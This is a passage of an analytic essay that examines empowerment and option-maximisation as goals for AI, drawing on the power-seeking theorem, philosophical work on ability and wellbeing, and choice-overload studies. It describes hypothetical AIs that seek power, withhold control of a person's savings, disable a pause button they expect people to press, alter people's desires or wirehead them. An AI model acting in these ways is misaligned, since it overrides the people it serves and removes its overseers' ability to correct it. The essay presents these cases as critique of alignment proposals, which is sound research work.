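Cannell concedes that empowerment is a poor guide to the short term. An AI that optimised only for people's long-term power would object to someone buying an expensive meal to eat alone at home. He would therefore have the AI learn people's short-term preferences too, which is why his title includes the word "almost". He expects this to be fairly easy. The concession is larger than it looks, because every pleasure is short-term when it arrives, even a trip that someone spent thirty years saving for.

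### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the best-known formal support for step 1. They describe a goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. The POWER of a state s is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V(s) − R(s))

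Here R(s) is the reward for the present state, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from now on. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present reward, which the agent can't change, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of ½, while one that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

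The theorem concerns shuffles of a goal, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and settle permanently in one of two other states, and only its long-run average reward matters. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutting down is best in two, and continuing to run is best in four. With 1,000 other states to settle in, shutting down would be best in one shuffle in 1,001. In general, if one set of long-run possibilities contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many shuffles of any goal favour the first set as favour the second.

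This supports step 1 for perfect planners in fairly tidy worlds. Turner and colleagues caution that real systems rarely behave optimally and often see only part of their surroundings. Step 2 needs much more support. The agent in the example keeps running so that it can settle in the state it likes best. When it settles there, its POWER falls from ⅔ to ½, so an AI that maximised the agent's POWER would try to stop it from settling.

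The route with the most POWER can also be a detour. In one of their examples, the route with more POWER (¾ against ⅔) is the best choice for only a third of goals, because the other route is more direct. A very patient agent loses little by taking a detour, so this weakens Cannell's argument less than the problem of never settling does.

### Goals that nobody has

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to drawing conclusions about behaviour from shuffled goals. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a goal that favours robbery, but we learn nothing about this person from the swap. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles will favour some crime, but the person isn't much more likely to commit one. Thorstad is arguing against the prediction that AIs will seize power,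 but people's values aren't random either.

He also distinguishes between power being useful for an agent's goals and the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of his goals, and an AI that maximised his wealth might rob a bank to get it. He wouldn't do that even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

Another of Thorstad's examples, which bears on wireheading, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is best for most shuffles of a goal. A sealed virtual world with thousands of slightly different pleasures has the same structure, so an AI that maximised POWER might put people in one. The AI could discount the states in Dreamland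 as too alike for anyone to care which one they are in, but only if it knew something about what people value. Step 3 was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that without such knowledge, no way of ranking situations by power can both compare every pair and predict which one an agent would probably choose. His proof compares the power to avoid a bad outcome with the power to make a good one likelier. Suppose, for example, that a council assigns four flats by lottery. It could let applicants rule out one flat and give them an equal chance of each of the other three, or let them name a favourite, which they would get half the time, with a one-in-six chance of each of the others.

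| Applicant | Chance of a suitable flat if she rules one out | Chance if she names a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Would take any flat except the one above a nightclub | 100% | 83% |
| Wants only the flat next to her mother's | 33% | 50% |

An AI that didn't know which applicant it was helping couldn't tell which rule gave her more power. The comparison is easy when one situation offers everything another does and more, but Tarsney notes that most real choices rule out some options. He makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, which would tempt agents with nearly any goal. This supports Cannell's proposal if a superintelligence could give someone that much power, though it couldn't give such power to two people who wanted incompatible things.

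### Objections in the comments

One commenter on Cannell's post asked him to separate three claims: that advanced AIs will have a robust concept of empowerment, that a known training method would make them maximise it for humanity, and that this would be good. The commenter doubted all three, arguing that a person can understand the word "empower" without knowing how to spend $1 trillion on empowering a pet turtle, and that an AI might have the same difficulty applying the concept to people in the far future. The commenter wanted researchers to write down an exact formula and teach it to the AI with many worked examples.

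Cannell replied that he would build empowerment into the AI as its basic goal, so the AI wouldn't have to learn the concept from everyday use. He agreed that pointing this goal at the right things in the AI's model of the world is a fundamental problem, but said that a selfish AI would face it too. Heitzig and Potham have since supplied a formula, but it needs a list of goals, which Cannell hoped to avoid.

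Another commenter imagined an AI that sits someone in front of a box that encrypts their movements and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every movement would lead to a different future, so the person would have enormous empowerment but no way to choose a future they liked. Cannell's post contains a possible answer, which is to count only what a person could realistically do. His example is that some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and channel capacity counts that money as already yours, although you could never work out the sequence. Under his suggestion, the box would add almost nothing to the person's empowerment, but the useless switches would still count, because anyone can work out how to flip a switch.

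Charlie Steiner objected that the AI would not care what people wanted power for, and would have a reason to stop them from using it up. Its ideal client would want power as an end in itself. Steiner compared instrumental convergence to rivers that all reach the same sea: "Being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." Cannell answered that each person's route to power is different, and that the AI would have no incentive to rewrite anyone's long-term goals. It would also have to preserve people's identities, and could earn money for them more easily than turn them into better earners. But he granted that it might have an incentive to make people as patient as itself, which would greatly change anyone who enjoys spending.

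Cannell also expects the AI to favour uploading people's minds to computers, and perhaps to want fewer biological humans. He thinks most human values would survive, because evolution gave us curiosity, ambition and even a sense of fun as ways of gaining power. Steiner replied that the things we enjoy are only more empowering than their opposites. An evening with friends may increase someone's influence more than an evening staring at a wall, but an AI that maximised influence would find something that increased it further.

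Stephen Zhao, who had considered doing research on human empowerment, argued that the outcome depends on the details of the definition. Zhao cited the assistant that hovered instead of landing, and said it is hard to decide how far ahead an AI should look. It misjudges what will help if it doesn't look far enough, but never lets people spend their money if it looks too far. Cannell largely agreed that details matter, but blamed the hovering on a badly chosen setting and a game too short for convergence.

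Cannell's post describes an experiment that gives each of them some support. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant to preserve another agent's choices in a maze. When the assistant looked only a short way ahead, it blocked the agent from entering a tunnel that offered few options. When it looked further, it stepped aside, and the agent reached a large reward at the far end. Looking further ahead solved the problem, as Cannell would expect, but this one setting determined whether the assistant helped or got in the way.

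Zhao also thinks that empowerment is unsafe to maximise even when carefully defined, because it can conflict with what people want. Tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip, protesters who have someone tie them to a tree, and people who want to die all give up options on purpose. Cannell replied that the tourists are exchanging money for knowledge and a good story, which brings social influence. Even if that is true, his AI would approve of the trip only if the knowledge and the story empowered the tourists more than the money they spent would have.

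### Altruism and more than one person

Someone may want other people to have power, fear being corrupted by it, or want to be unable to cause a disaster by accident. An AI that maximised that person's power would override these preferences, and Cannell agreed that the result could be tragic. He suggested maximising the power of humanity as a whole, perhaps by treating it as one coordinated agent, though he wasn't sure this would work. It might first require a theory of how a society should combine its members' interests.

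Treating humanity as one agent ignores conflicts between people. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever any of the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. If they want different toppings and won't give way, one friend can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't refuse that topping. A dictatorship might give humanity as a whole great power over the future while leaving nearly every human with none. Heitzig and Potham's rule guards against this by giving most weight to the people with the least power.

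### Saving and spending over two periods

Cannell's central inference is that, because power helps with almost any long-term goal, maximising power serves almost any such goal. But power is valuable as a means, and people benefit from most means only when they use them up.

Suppose Mira has £100, and whatever she doesn't spend in the first period grows ninefold by the second. Spending £x in a period gives her √x units of value. She is perfectly patient, so both periods count equally. Her AI tries to maximise the money she has at the end of each period, as a measure of what she could still do.

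| Plan | Spent in period 1 | Spent in period 2 | Left at the end | Value to Mira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's best plan | £10 | £810 | £0 | 31.6 |
| The AI saves for one period, then Mira spends | £0 | £900 | £0 | 30 |
| The AI saves throughout | £0 | £0 | £900 | 0 |

In the first period Cannell is nearly right. The AI saves £100 where Mira would have saved £90, so she loses only about 5% of the value she could have had, and the AI doesn't need to know what she wants to buy. In the second period the AI plans to spend nothing, whereas Mira would spend everything.

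Cannell attributes such conflicts to impatience or short planning, but Mira is perfectly patient and plans to the end. Adding more periods only postpones the conflict. If money grew ninefold in every period forever, waiting one more period would always triple the value of spending it, but someone who always waited would get nothing. As patience increases, the best plan may therefore look more and more like pure saving, which is worthless.

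Cannell also says an AI that truly empowered people would give them power over itself, so Mira could order it to release the £900. But if the AI expects her to spend the money, it has a reason to withhold that control. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham's AI has a reason to disable its pause button if it expects people to press it often. A safer design would build up her savings without maximising them, and let her decide when to spend. The AI would still need to know roughly what she was saving for, but it could ask her.

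## People with many options who feel bad

Mira would enjoy her money if her AI let her spend it, but some people feel bad whatever they are free to do. Nadia, another invented example, has savings, close friends and work she is good at, but she is in pain all day from a damaged nerve. Over the years she has learned to do everything she did before the injury. Her actions have the same effects as before, so her empowerment is the same as it would be without the pain.

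An AI using Heitzig and Potham's measure would have only a weak reason to treat Nadia's pain. Suppose she can reliably attain 1,000 of the goals on its list, and "being free of pain" would be one more. Curing her would add about 0.0014 bits to her score. Giving her a holiday home that makes ten new goals attainable would add about ten times as much.

A designer might list every goal twice, once with pain and once without. Nadia can swim in the sea with pain but not without it. A permanent cure would replace the 1,000 painful goals she can attain with 1,000 painless ones, leaving her score unchanged. A cure she could switch off would raise her score by one bit, because she could then attain all 2,000. Her score therefore rises if she can control the pain, but not if the pain is simply gone. Leaving the painful versions off the list would help, but only because the designer had made a judgement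 about feelings.

### Whether a benefit has to affect experience

Hedonists think that wellbeing consists only of feeling good and not feeling bad. They can argue against option-based targets as follows:

1. Whatever benefits Nadia must make her life better for her, and not just better by someone else's standards.
2. Her life can be better for her only if it feels different to her at some point.
3. Some options never make any difference to how her life feels, because she never uses them, enjoys having them or worries about losing them.
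4. So those options don't benefit her.

To reach full hedonism, they must add that the only thing that matters about an experience is how good or bad it feels.

The argument is most persuasive when two lives feel exactly the same to the people living them. For example, two women might live in identical houses, each with a door she never tries, but only one of the doors is locked. It is hard to say how the unlocked door benefits its owner.

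Critics usually dispute step 2. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they have deceived him for years. Few of us would want that life for our children. A hedonist can reply that real deceptions tend to come out and hurt people, so we carry our dislike of them over to a case where he never finds out. This may explain part of the reaction, but many people who allow for it still think the businessman's life went badly.

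Sen and Nussbaum both accept that feelings are part of what makes a life go well. That is enough reason to object to a target that ignores Nadia's pain, whoever is right about the businessman. A strict hedonist can still favour giving people options if options tend to make them feel better.

### Jam, chocolates and choice overload

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that having more options can make people less likely to choose any of them. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. According to the review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one, but only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. In a separate experiment, people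 who chose from 6 chocolates rated their choice 6.3 out of 7 on average, and those who chose from 30 rated it 5.5. The review mistakenly attributes this finding about satisfaction to the jam buyers.

In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined these results with every other experiment they could find, published or not. Their effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A positive d means people did worse with more options.

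| Experiment | Options compared | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original jam study | 6 and 24 | 249 | 0.77 |
| Original chocolate study | 6 and 30 | 67 | 0.88 |
| Jam study repeated in Germany | 6 and 24 | 504 | 0.02 |
| Chocolate study repeated | 6 and 30 | 80 | −0.20 |
| Repeated with jelly beans | 6 and 30 | 66 | −0.27 |
| All 50 experiments | 7 and 34 on average | 5,036 | 0.02 |

The overall average effect is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Journal articles were more likely to report overload than unpublished work, and older studies were more likely to report it than newer ones. The results therefore don't support the idea that more options generally make people worse off, but they also don't support the hope that more options make people feel better. Going from 7 options to 34 adds about 2.3 bits of choice, and on average this had no measurable benefit.

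An average of zero could hide large effects in both directions. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found more overload when the options were complicated, the decision was difficult, people didn't know what they liked, or they wanted to choose with little effort. Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect was significant. They also concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and switching afterwards were interchangeable measures of overload. But McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, used a more detailed statistical model and found that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the measure.

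*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) proposes that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a turning point and then falls, and that the turning point varies. If a beginner is most satisfied with a choice of 10 wines and an expert with 50, going from 6 wines to 24 could make the beginner less satisfied and the expert more so. This would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no single curve that fitted all the experiments. Zhang and Xu inferred the varying turning point from conflicting results, mostly in experiments that compared only two menu sizes, so it still needs direct tests.

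Scheibehenne and colleagues describe single experiments in which extra options lowered satisfaction only when people were in a hurry, or only when nobody had sorted the options into categories. An AI assistant could help by sorting the options and giving people time. This might not be enough, since *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* reports, based on measurements of brain activity and gaze, that making a choice less demanding did not prevent overload.

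### Too few options, and options people would be happier without

Outside the laboratory, people more often say they have too little choice than too much. *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations* (Reutskaja et al., 2022) surveyed 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. It asked how many options they had, and how many they would ideally like, when choosing things such as soft drinks, homes, doctors and jobs. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* reports that people had fewer options than they wanted 51% of the time and more than they wanted 14% of the time. Having too few was also associated with a larger drop in satisfaction than having too many. Dissatisfaction may cause some of this association, because someone who dislikes their doctor will wish they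 had had others to choose from.

*Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* avoids that problem by assigning people to menus of 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises. People with 4 or 16 options were more satisfied with their decision than people with 1, and seemed more likely to do an exercise. The first few options probably matter most, and they matter more when people are choosing a doctor than when they are choosing jam.

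Being able to reverse a choice is also an option, and people may be happier without it. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) studied photography students who were choosing which of their prints to keep. Students who could change their minds later liked their prints less than those who couldn't. The students didn't expect this to make a difference, and most participants wanted the chance to change their minds. In 2011, Lottie Bullens and colleagues found that a reversible decision keeps taking up working memory, which may explain the effect. Researchers have tested the effect of reversibility far less than choice overload. The choice of prints was also a minor one, and being able to leave a bad marriage would be worth a small loss of satisfaction.

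People will also give up money to keep options they don't need. In a computer game designed by Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004), players had a limited number of clicks with which to earn money in three rooms. All the rooms paid the same on average, and moving between them used up a click. When the doors to unvisited rooms gradually shrank and disappeared, players kept going back to save them and earned less. Keeping options open is often sensible outside the game, because an abandoned career, for example, may turn out to be the better one. But an AI that judged options by what people sacrifice to keep them would sometimes value them too highly.

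### Whether freer people are happier

Surveys of whole countries show a stronger link between options and wellbeing. In the World Values Survey, people rate from 1 to 10 how much free choice and control they have over their lives. The economist Paolo Verme (2009) found that these ratings predicted life satisfaction better than income, health, employment or marriage did. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues (2008) found that happiness rose in 45 of 52 countries between 1981 and 2007, and linked much of the rise to a growing sense of free choice.

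These studies measure how free people feel, which can differ from how free they are. Depression can make someone feel both powerless and dissatisfied, which would produce the same correlation even if options had no effect on mood. An AI could also make people feel freer without making them any freer.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2009) report that American women's happiness fell after the 1970s, both in absolute terms and relative to men's, even though women gained many opportunities. The fall was small and has many possible causes. Still, the period would be a slight loss for women under a target based on reported feelings, despite being a large gain under one based on options.

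Most women today would presumably refuse to go back. A hedonist can answer that people are poor judges of how a different life would feel. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) explains that when we imagine a blind person's life, we tend to imagine becoming blind rather than being blind, and so overestimate the misery. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of happiness, but a woman who won't give up her career may not be making one, because she may value the career more than the extra happiness.

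### Three replies on behalf of options

Defenders of capabilities can say that feeling well is a functioning. If no treatment exists for Nadia's pain, she has no real opportunity to be free of it, so she lacks a capability that almost everyone else has. This answers the charge that Sen's approach ignores her. How much the AI does for her then depends on how much weight it gives to freedom from pain. If that weight is too small, the AI will still favor the holiday home, but if it gives happiness a large weight without a limit, it will favor the electrode again.

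Nussbaum's thresholds deal with this better. One of them covers pleasure and pain, so Nadia has a claim that more holiday homes can't satisfy. Someone too depressed to enjoy anything also falls short, even with money and friends, because they lack the internal capability for pleasure. Her list is less help to a person who is just above the threshold and mildly unhappy for forty years. It also answers the objection by including feelings, which a measure in bits does not include.

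Someone who measures options in bits can give the third reply, which is that pain usually interferes with sleep, concentration and movement, so relieving it lets people do more. This is true of most severe pain, so even an AI that cares only about options has a reason to treat most patients. The problem is that such an AI values relief only because it gives people more options.

Suppose Nadia's pain did limit her, cutting her attainable goals from 1,000 to 500. One drug removes the pain but makes her drowsy, which leaves her with 900 goals. Another doesn't reduce the pain but stops it from interfering with what she does, so she gets all 1,000 back. The first adds about 0.85 bits and the second adds 1 bit. An AI that maximised her options would choose the second drug, and she would still be in as much pain as before. If she had already learned to cope with the pain, the AI would give her neither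 drug, because neither would increase her options.

### Infants, people with severe disabilities, and animals

Some beings can use few options, no matter what anyone offers them. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. A baby on an operating table can't do anything either way, so anaesthetic doesn't change its options at that moment. An AI that looks far ahead would value the adult the baby will become, and would avoid anything that harmed the baby's development. But a dying baby won't become an adult, and pain relief may be the only way left to benefit it.

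The philosopher Eva Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who can't speak or look after herself but delights in music and affection. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum uses the same list of capabilities for people with severe cognitive disabilities as for everyone else, and lets a guardian exercise some of them on a person's behalf. This works for voting or managing money. But when empowerment is measured in bits, a guardian's choices count as the guardian's influence, not the person's.

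Because Heitzig and Potham's rule favours whoever has least power, an AI following it would give high priority to adding options for someone like Sesha. With their inequality parameter at 1, taking a person from one attainable goal to two lowers the total that the AI minimises by ½, which is more than any gain to someone who already has two. A large button that turned music on and off would score very well, and it would be a real gain for someone who could press it, but if the person couldn't, the AI would have no reason to prefer music to silence.

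Animals raise the same problem on a larger scale. Empowerment counts against keeping a hen in a cage where she can barely turn round, but not against a painful disease that leaves her movements unchanged. Heitzig and Potham's objective concerns only human power, so it ignores the hen, and caging her might raise the score by making eggs cheaper. Bentham thought that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Felt wellbeing may be a poor sole target for healthy adults, but no measure of options can replace it for a hen or a dying baby.

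### Adding a floor under suffering

A designer could combine the two by having an AI expand people's options while keeping everyone's felt wellbeing above a minimum. AI Safety Book describes a mechanism that could do part of this, which it calls an artificial conscience. A separate model predicts how each action would affect people's wellbeing, and the AI subtracts a penalty from the value of any action that would take wellbeing below a threshold:

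adjusted value = original value − penalty, if predicted wellbeing is below the threshold

In one of the book's examples, a wellbeing model scores touching a coin to a charger's exposed prongs at −6. Amazon's Alexa once suggested this as a challenge to a ten-year-old girl. With a threshold of −5, the penalty would apply to that suggestion.

The mechanism is meant to stop an AI from causing harm, and it does less for people who are already suffering. If Nadia's wellbeing is 2 out of 10 and the threshold is 4, an action that raised it to 3 would receive the same penalty as one that left it at 2. The AI would do better to first minimise how far people fall below the threshold, as with Nussbaum's thresholds, then expand their options as far as it can. The invented numbers below show how that rule would work for Nadia.

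| What the AI does | Nadia's felt wellbeing | Shortfall | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the holiday home | 2 | 2 | 1,010 |
| Repairs the nerve | 6 | 0 | 1,001 |
| Fits an electrode that keeps her blissful and still | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The AI repairs the nerve, because the electrode would take away nearly all of Nadia's options and the extra bliss wouldn't count in its favour. The order of the two parts matters. An AI told to maximise felt wellbeing without reducing anyone's options would give her an electrode that left her able to walk around, and would turn it up as far as it could.

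The floor makes wireheading possible again, though in fewer cases. Suppose a man's wellbeing falls to 3 after his wife dies. The AI can't bring her back, and company might take months to help, but an implant could raise him to 4 today without removing any of his options. Under this rule, the AI would give him the implant. If he were miserable because his employer mistreated him, the AI would also have a reason to help him find another job, since that would add to his options, but it would still use the implant in the meantime.

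Acting directly on the nervous system is sometimes justified. Painkillers do it, and blocking a faulty signal would improve Nadia's life. Her pain no longer gives her useful information, while the widower's grief reflects what he has lost. Nussbaum draws this distinction by covering only pain that does a person no good. But the AI would have to judge which pains do some good, and a floor defined only by how people feel leaves out that judgement.

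If the floor always takes priority, the AI might act before people suffer. Anyone might fall below 4 next year, so an implant that prevented this would reduce the expected shortfall even for cheerful people, and no loss of options could outweigh even a tiny reduction. The AI could also remove a shortfall by killing the person who had it, because the dead don't feel anything. The value of options would normally count against killing, but this rule puts options second, and their value is close to zero for a hen or a dying baby. A designer would need to tolerate some risk of suffering and to forbid killing separately.

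A better floor for adults who can decide for themselves would guarantee them effective relief that they may refuse. Nadia would have her nerve repaired, the widower could keep his grief, and nobody would be given an implant without agreeing to it. But this makes the floor a capability again, so it wouldn't help people who can't ask for relief. For them, the AI would have to aim at how they feel, within limits set by someone else on how it may change their feelings.

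## A person who keeps every option but no longer wants to use any

Unlike Nadia, who has plenty of options but is in pain, Leo, another invented example, feels fine. Each morning he can go to his workshop, visit his brother, swim or stay at home, and he used to do each of these about equally often. Then an AI altered something in his brain. The workshop is still open, his brother is still glad to see him, and he is as fit as ever, but he now stays at home on 97 mornings out of 100. He isn't sad about this, and if you ask him why he stays at home, he says there is nothing he wants to do.

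An AI whose goal is to satisfy people's desires could remove most of those desires, because someone with few desires is easy to satisfy. An AI that maximises options could do the same for a less obvious reason, which is to stop people from using their options up. For example, it could leave every shop open but remove Mira's wish to buy anything, so that she keeps her savings and the options they give her. The change is wireheading only if it makes people feel better, for instance by sparing them frustration.

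### Patients who act when someone asks them to

Brain damage occasionally does something similar. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described two patients who had almost stopped doing anything unprompted, although their muscles and reasoning still worked. A wasp sting had caused the damage in one case and carbon monoxide in the other. Neurologists call the condition psychic akinesia, auto-activation deficit or athymhormia. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* classes it as the most severe form of apathy.

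*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, a 2004 review by the neurologist Michel Habib, gives several case histories. The patients had damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and the damaged areas were often very small. One patient was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning and also loved gardening, reading and fine food. After his illness he said that he had "no go" and did things only because he ought to. He still did some of his teaching as a routine, and he went to board meetings but never spoke on his own initiative. At his appointments he sat silent and motionless until the neurologist asked him a question, then gave a brief and sensible answer. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. In seven years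 he never complained, seemed bored or showed signs of depression.

A retired police officer made no plans and never asked for food, even after more than a day without eating. He ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. A 19-year-old woman sat on a village bench in Corsica from morning until after sunset because her parents had left her there to rest. On another day she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed where she was when the shade of her umbrella moved.

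No external obstacle kept these patients from acting. According to the report of the young woman's case, such patients carry out any activity correctly once someone prompts them to start, although Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails.

Drive can also come back. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine et al., 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he came out of his coma, he neither spoke nor started any activity unless prompted, and he said his mind was completely empty. Doctors tried three drugs to restore his drive, and none made a noticeable difference. Three years after the overdose, however, he was choosing films to watch, going shopping and dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the 15-month assessment, but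 his memory and planning were still poor. The professor showed roughly the reverse pattern, losing his drive but keeping most of his intellect. Leo's case depends on drive and intellect being separable in this way.

It is less clear what the patients have lost. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2008) compared 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit with 13 who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication for it. The groups did equally well when the researchers told them how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In another task, squeezing harder won more money. The Parkinson's patients adjusted their force to the sum on offer, but the patients with auto-activation deficit didn't. Yet the sums affected skin sweating, a rough sign of emotional response, equally in both groups. So people with auto-activation deficit may still register that something is worth having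 without being moved to get it. An AI could in principle remove a person's sense that something is worth having, their drive to get it, or both.

This evidence comes from a small number of patients, most of whom had other impairments too. Even the professor did very badly on a card-sorting test of flexible thinking. The conclusion that the patients felt no distress also depends partly on trusting the self-reports of people who show little facial expression and say little. Habib cites a survey in which fewer than half of British neurologists and psychiatrists thought that disorders of drive were distinct from depression. Habib thinks they are distinct, because depressed people feel sad and have negative thoughts, and these patients reported neither.

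*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes other people with brain injuries, who often talk about their plans and goals but lack the drive to begin. An AI that reminded them would be helping them pursue their own aims. Leo might well go swimming if an AI reminded him, but the aim would be the AI's.

### Leo's mornings in bits

Suppose Leo can reliably reach all four outcomes, so that if he sets out for the pool, he gets there. His channel capacity is then log₂(4) = 2 bits both before and after the AI's intervention, because it depends only on what his actions could bring about.

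Effective empowerment depends on what he does. When every action leads reliably to its own outcome, its value for a single morning is simply the uncertainty about his choice:

before: −4 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25) = 2 bits

after: −0.97 × log₂(0.97) − 3 × 0.01 × log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits

Leo's individual power is also 2 bits before and after, provided he would certainly attain each of the four goals if he pursued it.

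Before the intervention, Leo did what he felt like each morning, so you could tell what he wanted from where he went, and goal revelation was 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that revelation is zero whenever behaviour doesn't depend on goals. Leo still goes out on a few mornings, but only by chance. Those mornings account for his remaining 0.24 bits of effective empowerment, but you can't infer what he wants from them.

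The table adds Vera, a painter who has the same four options. On 97 mornings out of 100 she wants to stay at home and paint, and she wants each of the other three options on one morning. She always does what she wants. The last row shows what would happen if the AI made Leo choose at random.

| Person | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Individual power | Goal revelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
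| Leo before | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Leo after | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Vera | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Leo choosing at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

An AI that maximised channel capacity or individual power would have no reason to leave Leo's motives alone, because changing them affects neither score. An AI that maximised effective empowerment would have a reason to leave them alone, but it would also have a reason to disturb Vera, who is doing what she loves, and it could score well by having Leo toss coins. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that this conflict is hard to avoid because people who pursue a goal sensibly tend to act predictably given that goal, while the most information flows when people act at random.

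*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats people's current behaviour as a guide to which outcomes are useful to them, which is reasonable until the AI has changed that behaviour. If Leo does what he is told, as many of the patients did, the AI could restore his 2 bits by picking one of the four activities at random each morning and telling him to do it. His actions would again determine where he ended up, but he wouldn't have chosen them. A designer could fix this case by treating the instruction as part of the situation, since Leo's action then adds no information, but this would be much harder with months of hints and suggestions.

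Goal revelation comes closest to distinguishing Leo from Vera. The gap between them is only 0.24 bits if the observer knows how often Vera wants each thing. It widens to 2 bits if the observer starts by assuming that all four goals are equally likely, because Vera would always go swimming if she wanted to swim. But the observer then has to know what people would do if they had goals they hardly ever have, which is the point in dispute for Leo.

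### Whether Leo is able to go swimming

Leo's 2 bits of individual power depend on what he would do if he pursued a goal. Philosophers have long argued about a very similar idea, the conditional analysis of ability, which says that you are able to do something if and only if you would do it if you tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities quotes David Hume, who thought that this kind of liberty belongs to everyone who isn't "a prisoner and in chains". By that standard, Leo is able to go swimming.

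In 1968 Keith Lehrer raised what became the standard objection to the conditional analysis. Suppose someone offers you a bowl of red sweets, but you have a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind you of drops of blood. You can't choose to take one, so you are unable to take one. Yet the conditional analysis wrongly implies that you are able, because you would take one if you chose to.

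The opposite objection concerns a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the analysis implies that she was unable to make it, although she seems to have had the ability. Individual power handles this case well because it uses her probability of success, which one miss hardly changes. But probabilities don't help with the sweets, since your chance of success if you tried to take one is close to 100%.

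Philosophers have tried to rescue the analysis in several ways, most of which run into trouble with Leo too:

- Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable. But the person with the aversion can't have the desire, and neither can Leo.
- Christopher Peacocke added that trying must be a close possibility, meaning one that we can't safely rely on not happening. This rules out a permanent aversion. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies with an aversion that comes and goes unpredictably. Trying is then always a close possibility, but you still can't take a sweet while the mood lasts. An AI that suppressed Leo's wants at irregular intervals would escape Peacocke's condition in the same way.
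- Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that you are able to do something if there is a "practically available" action that would achieve it if you tried. They don't say what makes an action practically available, which is what an AI would need to know about Leo.
- Michael Fara treats abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of glass. A glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if you hit it. Leo might likewise still have the ability to go swimming, with the AI's intervention getting in the way.

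Randolph Clarke's reply to Fara is the most useful of these ideas for understanding Leo. Clarke argues that if something would stop you from acting, and it isn't up to you whether it is there, then it isn't up to you whether you use your ability. If we extend this from acting to trying, it separates Leo from Vera, because it is up to Vera whether she paints this morning but not up to Leo whether he goes out. However, Clarke doesn't give a way to calculate how far something is up to a person.

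Heitzig and Potham could try to put Leo's condition into their AI's model of human behaviour. Suppose the model predicts that, whichever goal he had, he would have only a 1% chance of reaching each of the three places outside. He has already attained the goal of being at home, so his individual power is

log₂(1 + 3 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.0004 bits

The man's empowerment is therefore 2 bits or almost zero, depending on how the model predicts a goal would affect him. A model trained on people in general would probably give 2 bits, since most people who want to swim do go swimming, and the AI would gain nothing by correcting this overestimate.

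### Wants that shrink although the options don't

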